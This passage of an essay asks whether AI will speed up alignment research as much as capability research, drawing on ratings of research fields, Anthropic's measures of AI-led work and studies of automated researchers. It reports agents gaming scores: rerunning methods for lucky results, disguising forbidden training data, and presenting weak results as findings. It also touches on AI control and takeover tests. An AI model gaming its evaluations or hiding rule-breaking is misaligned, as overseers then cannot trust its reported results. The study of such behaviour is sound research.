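|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (studying what happens inside models) | 3.88 | 5.53 | 4.57 |
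| Alignment theory | 1.38 | 4.04 | 1.60 |
| Scalable oversight (helping people judge work that is too hard for them) | 3.88 | 4.76 | 3.94 |
| AI control (using models safely even if they are misaligned) | 4.38 | 5.78 | 4.82 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 3.62 | 5.93 | 5.23 |
| **Average for safety** | 3.43 | 5.21 | 4.03 |
| Pre-training algorithms | 7.50 | 5.37 | 6.70 |
| Post-training methods | 7.38 | 6.21 | 6.96 |
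| Training data | 6.00 | 6.22 | 7.18 |
| Software that lets models act as agents | 7.50 | 7.35 | 7.65 |
| Efficiency of training and use | 9.12 | 7.09 | 7.84 |
| **Average for capability** | 7.50 | 6.45 | 7.27 |

Capability research scores higher than alignment research on average, 6.45 to 5.21. But by the overall score, AI should speed up interpretability, AI control and tests for dangerous capabilities before it speeds up pre-training algorithms. Researchers can measure how a new pre-training method affects the loss, but this takes a lot of compute, which AI workers can't supply. Pre-training algorithms score only 2.12 on the labour-or-compute criterion. Without that criterion, their overall score rises from 5.37 to 6.70.

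Alignment theory's score moves in the opposite direction, falling from 4.04 to 1.60 without the labour factor. It gets a 10 on that factor because it needs thinkers and almost no compute. The overall score is probably too high, because a weighted average lets the 10 for needing labour make up for a 1.38 for feedback. Even a million extra theorists would be of little use if the field couldn't tell which of them were right.

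The numbers are judgements, and less exact than their two decimal places imply. Wehner spent about a week on the forecast. He skimmed papers from each field, rated the fields himself, and averaged his ratings with those of three AI models, giving his own more weight. He says he is quite uncertain about both the ratings and the weights. But the conclusion doesn't depend on fear of sabotage, since removing that factor shrinks the gap between the two averages only from 1.24 points to 0.94.

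One commenter thought the model underestimated a growing problem for capability research, which is that AIs take longer to test as they become more capable. If an AI can do most tasks that take a week, the obvious way to test whether a change has improved it is to give it harder tasks, but that takes a very long time. Developers have to speed up the test or find a faster proxy. Pre-training already has a good proxy in the loss, and efficiency research doesn't need one because it holds capability constant. Quick feedback will become harder and harder to get in other areas of capability research, while many alignment experiments need only minutes or hours.

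The commenter conceded that the natural test of alignment would take the longest, because researchers would have to wait until an AI was powerful enough to take over and then see whether it did. Nobody was ever going to run that test, so alignment researchers already use quicker proxies. This is a good reason to expect capability research's advantage in feedback to shrink, but the proxies help alignment only if they reveal the failures that matter.

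### What agents do with a metric and without one

AI systems are already very good at improving a metric that someone else has chosen. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that it gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

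Anthropic warns that real training has not become 52 times as fast. The figure depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was. Comparing models with each other and with people is more informative.

Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research and development AI does. Its index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 4, the AI "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI* (2026), the share of work at level 4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and none had reached level 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) adds that Anthropic drew the index from its own work records, including Slack messages.

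The 26% covers all of this work together, so it doesn't show whether Claude leads more capability research than alignment research. Raj reports that in one week in July, safety research used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development, but about 12% of the portion used for AI-driven work. This is weak evidence that safety isn't more neglected in AI-driven work than in other work. But Anthropic cautions that compute is a poor measure of effort, since safety research can take a lot of time and little compute.

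Leading a task is also different from speeding up a field. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that AI had made its AI research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research was moving twice as fast. That is well short of the tenfold speed-up in Wehner's forecast.

Agents do much worse when they have to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and access to computing hardware. The papers' original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers as they would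 any other submission.

One agent's paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other's scored 1, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without help, and the directions they first proposed were close to the authors' own. But the agents tested their ideas on small datasets they had picked by hand or made up, and presented weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

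AI reviewers also assessed the agents' papers, and in dozens of rounds they never recommended accepting one. They raised many of the faults that the human authors found later, but the agents usually responded by adding caveats and kept working on the same unpromising ideas.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the new model failed in nearly all the same ways, so the failures probably weren't specific to one model or set of tools. The tests took place before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

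These failures are bad news for automated alignment research, but capability research has open questions too. Anthropic responds that paradigm-shifting ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That may be true of how researchers spend their time, but it fits less well with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that two large changes produced most of the compute savings they could account for. Agents that are good only at improving a number might therefore make capability research much faster but still depend on people for the next big idea.

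Models' research judgement may be improving. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another model, which knew how the session had ended, rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion above the human's actual next move 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. But in 127 other cases, where the human's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions were rated higher only about 20% of the time.

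### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

Some alignment problems do have metrics, and the agents did well on these. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten faults, including flattery, deception and giving in to jailbreaks. For each one, they picked three to five public benchmarks and a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) with plenty of room to improve.

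Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would read what the others had tried, propose a training method, train the model on one chip for about half an hour, and send it to a separate program for scoring. The rules barred agents from seeing the test questions and from training the model to copy a stronger one.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the remaining gap that the method closed:

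$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

If a model's score rises from 0.6 to 0.8, for instance, the method has closed half the gap. The researchers combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any of them shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't succeed by teaching the model to pass a single test. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would get 0.33 from an ordinary average, but 0 from a geometric mean.

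For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and did well in most automated audits. Variety in the benchmarks seems to have mattered, because agents that worked on only one found nothing that carried over.

"Mitigate" here means that the faults became less common but did not disappear. In two runs on flattery, the agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. After training, all ten models were also worse at following precise instructions, and the check for lost ability could not detect drops smaller than about 11 points.

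Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. People proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human one. The comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. It is therefore better evidence of how much repeated trial and error can achieve than of whether the agents had better ideas. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't help them, though, so they apparently didn't need people to suggest a direction.

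A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, an agent had rerun a method to try to get a better score by chance. In a few, an agent had tried to disguise forbidden training data.

In a test closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, that version scored 65% on an automated audit covering all ten faults. The released Claude Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the early version's score on that audit, so the 65% may overstate how well the model would behave elsewhere.

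### Whether alignment now has metrics of its own

These results partly answer Griffin's question. When people already understand a fault, researchers can safely collect fairly direct feedback on it, and an AI can use that feedback to find a remedy. Some alignment research now consists of raising a score. Premise 3, that alignment has no number comparable to loss, therefore looks weaker than it did when researchers had few ways to score a model's behavior.

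But before the agents could start, people had to notice that models flatter their users, decide that this was a problem and build several tests for it. Researchers lowering loss didn't have to do this for each new skill. Chen and colleagues warn about unknown and rare faults, because agents have nothing to improve where nobody has written a benchmark. They also note that their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took only half an hour. If the worst failures appear only after a model has been working for days, agents will get far fewer attempts. This weakens the hope that alignment researchers can keep relying on short experiments while capability researchers wait for long ones.

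Researchers can now also measure progress on a problem that was once purely conceptual, how people could supervise an AI more capable than they are. They train a strong model on the answers of a weaker one, which stands in for the human supervisors. For example, the weak model might get 60% of answers right, and the strong model might get 80% when trained on correct answers. If the strong model gets 75% when trained on the weak model's answers, it has recovered three quarters of the gap between 60% and 80%.

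Anthropic reports that two human researchers recovered about 23% of such a gap in a week, while Claude agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. The agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to the company's full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring. Calculating the score also requires correct answers, which nobody would have when supervising an AI on questions no human can answer.

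Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, nevertheless sees measures like this one as grounds for optimism. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he argues that human researchers need only a model that matches them at alignment research and that they can trust to do it; they don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. They can judge the model's work because alignment research is their own field. He reasons that if people could eventually have solved the problem, such a model can solve it too, and faster.

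Leike admits that current methods work "on easy mode", because people can still understand what models write. His team spent much of 2025 on hard tasks without clear answers and made little progress. If models never develop good research judgement, his fallback is to let them try a great many things, keep the interesting results and have other models replicate those. He adds that his team spends very little time choosing what to work on.

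That last point is weaker than it sounds, because a bad decision made in an hour can waste a year of work. Tests that Kirgis and colleagues ran later also show a limit to the fallback. Their AI reviewers were reasonably good at rejecting bad work, but the agents had nothing better to replace it with.

Jacob Pfau replied that Leike had overlooked how scientists correct each other's mistakes. Human researchers have different blind spots, so one group catches what another has missed, but copies of one model are likely to miss the same things. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 20% chance of overlooking a certain flaw. All five will overlook it in about one of every 3,000 papers that contain it if their mistakes are independent, but in one of every five if they are copies with the same blind spot.

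Pfau argued that checking only the difficult decisions wouldn't solve this, because research requires small judgements throughout. Even an agent writing ordinary code has to decide what to plot and which odd results to mention. He also expected these judgements to get worse as models go beyond what people have done, since there will be less human work for them to learn from.

Leike agreed that shared mistakes were a worry, but thought most of the small judgements don't matter much. He expected people to keep checking the important results for some time, so they could notice the mistakes and correct for them. How long that lasts depends on whether people can keep up with the work. Anthropic says human review has already become a bottleneck as Claude writes more of the company's code.
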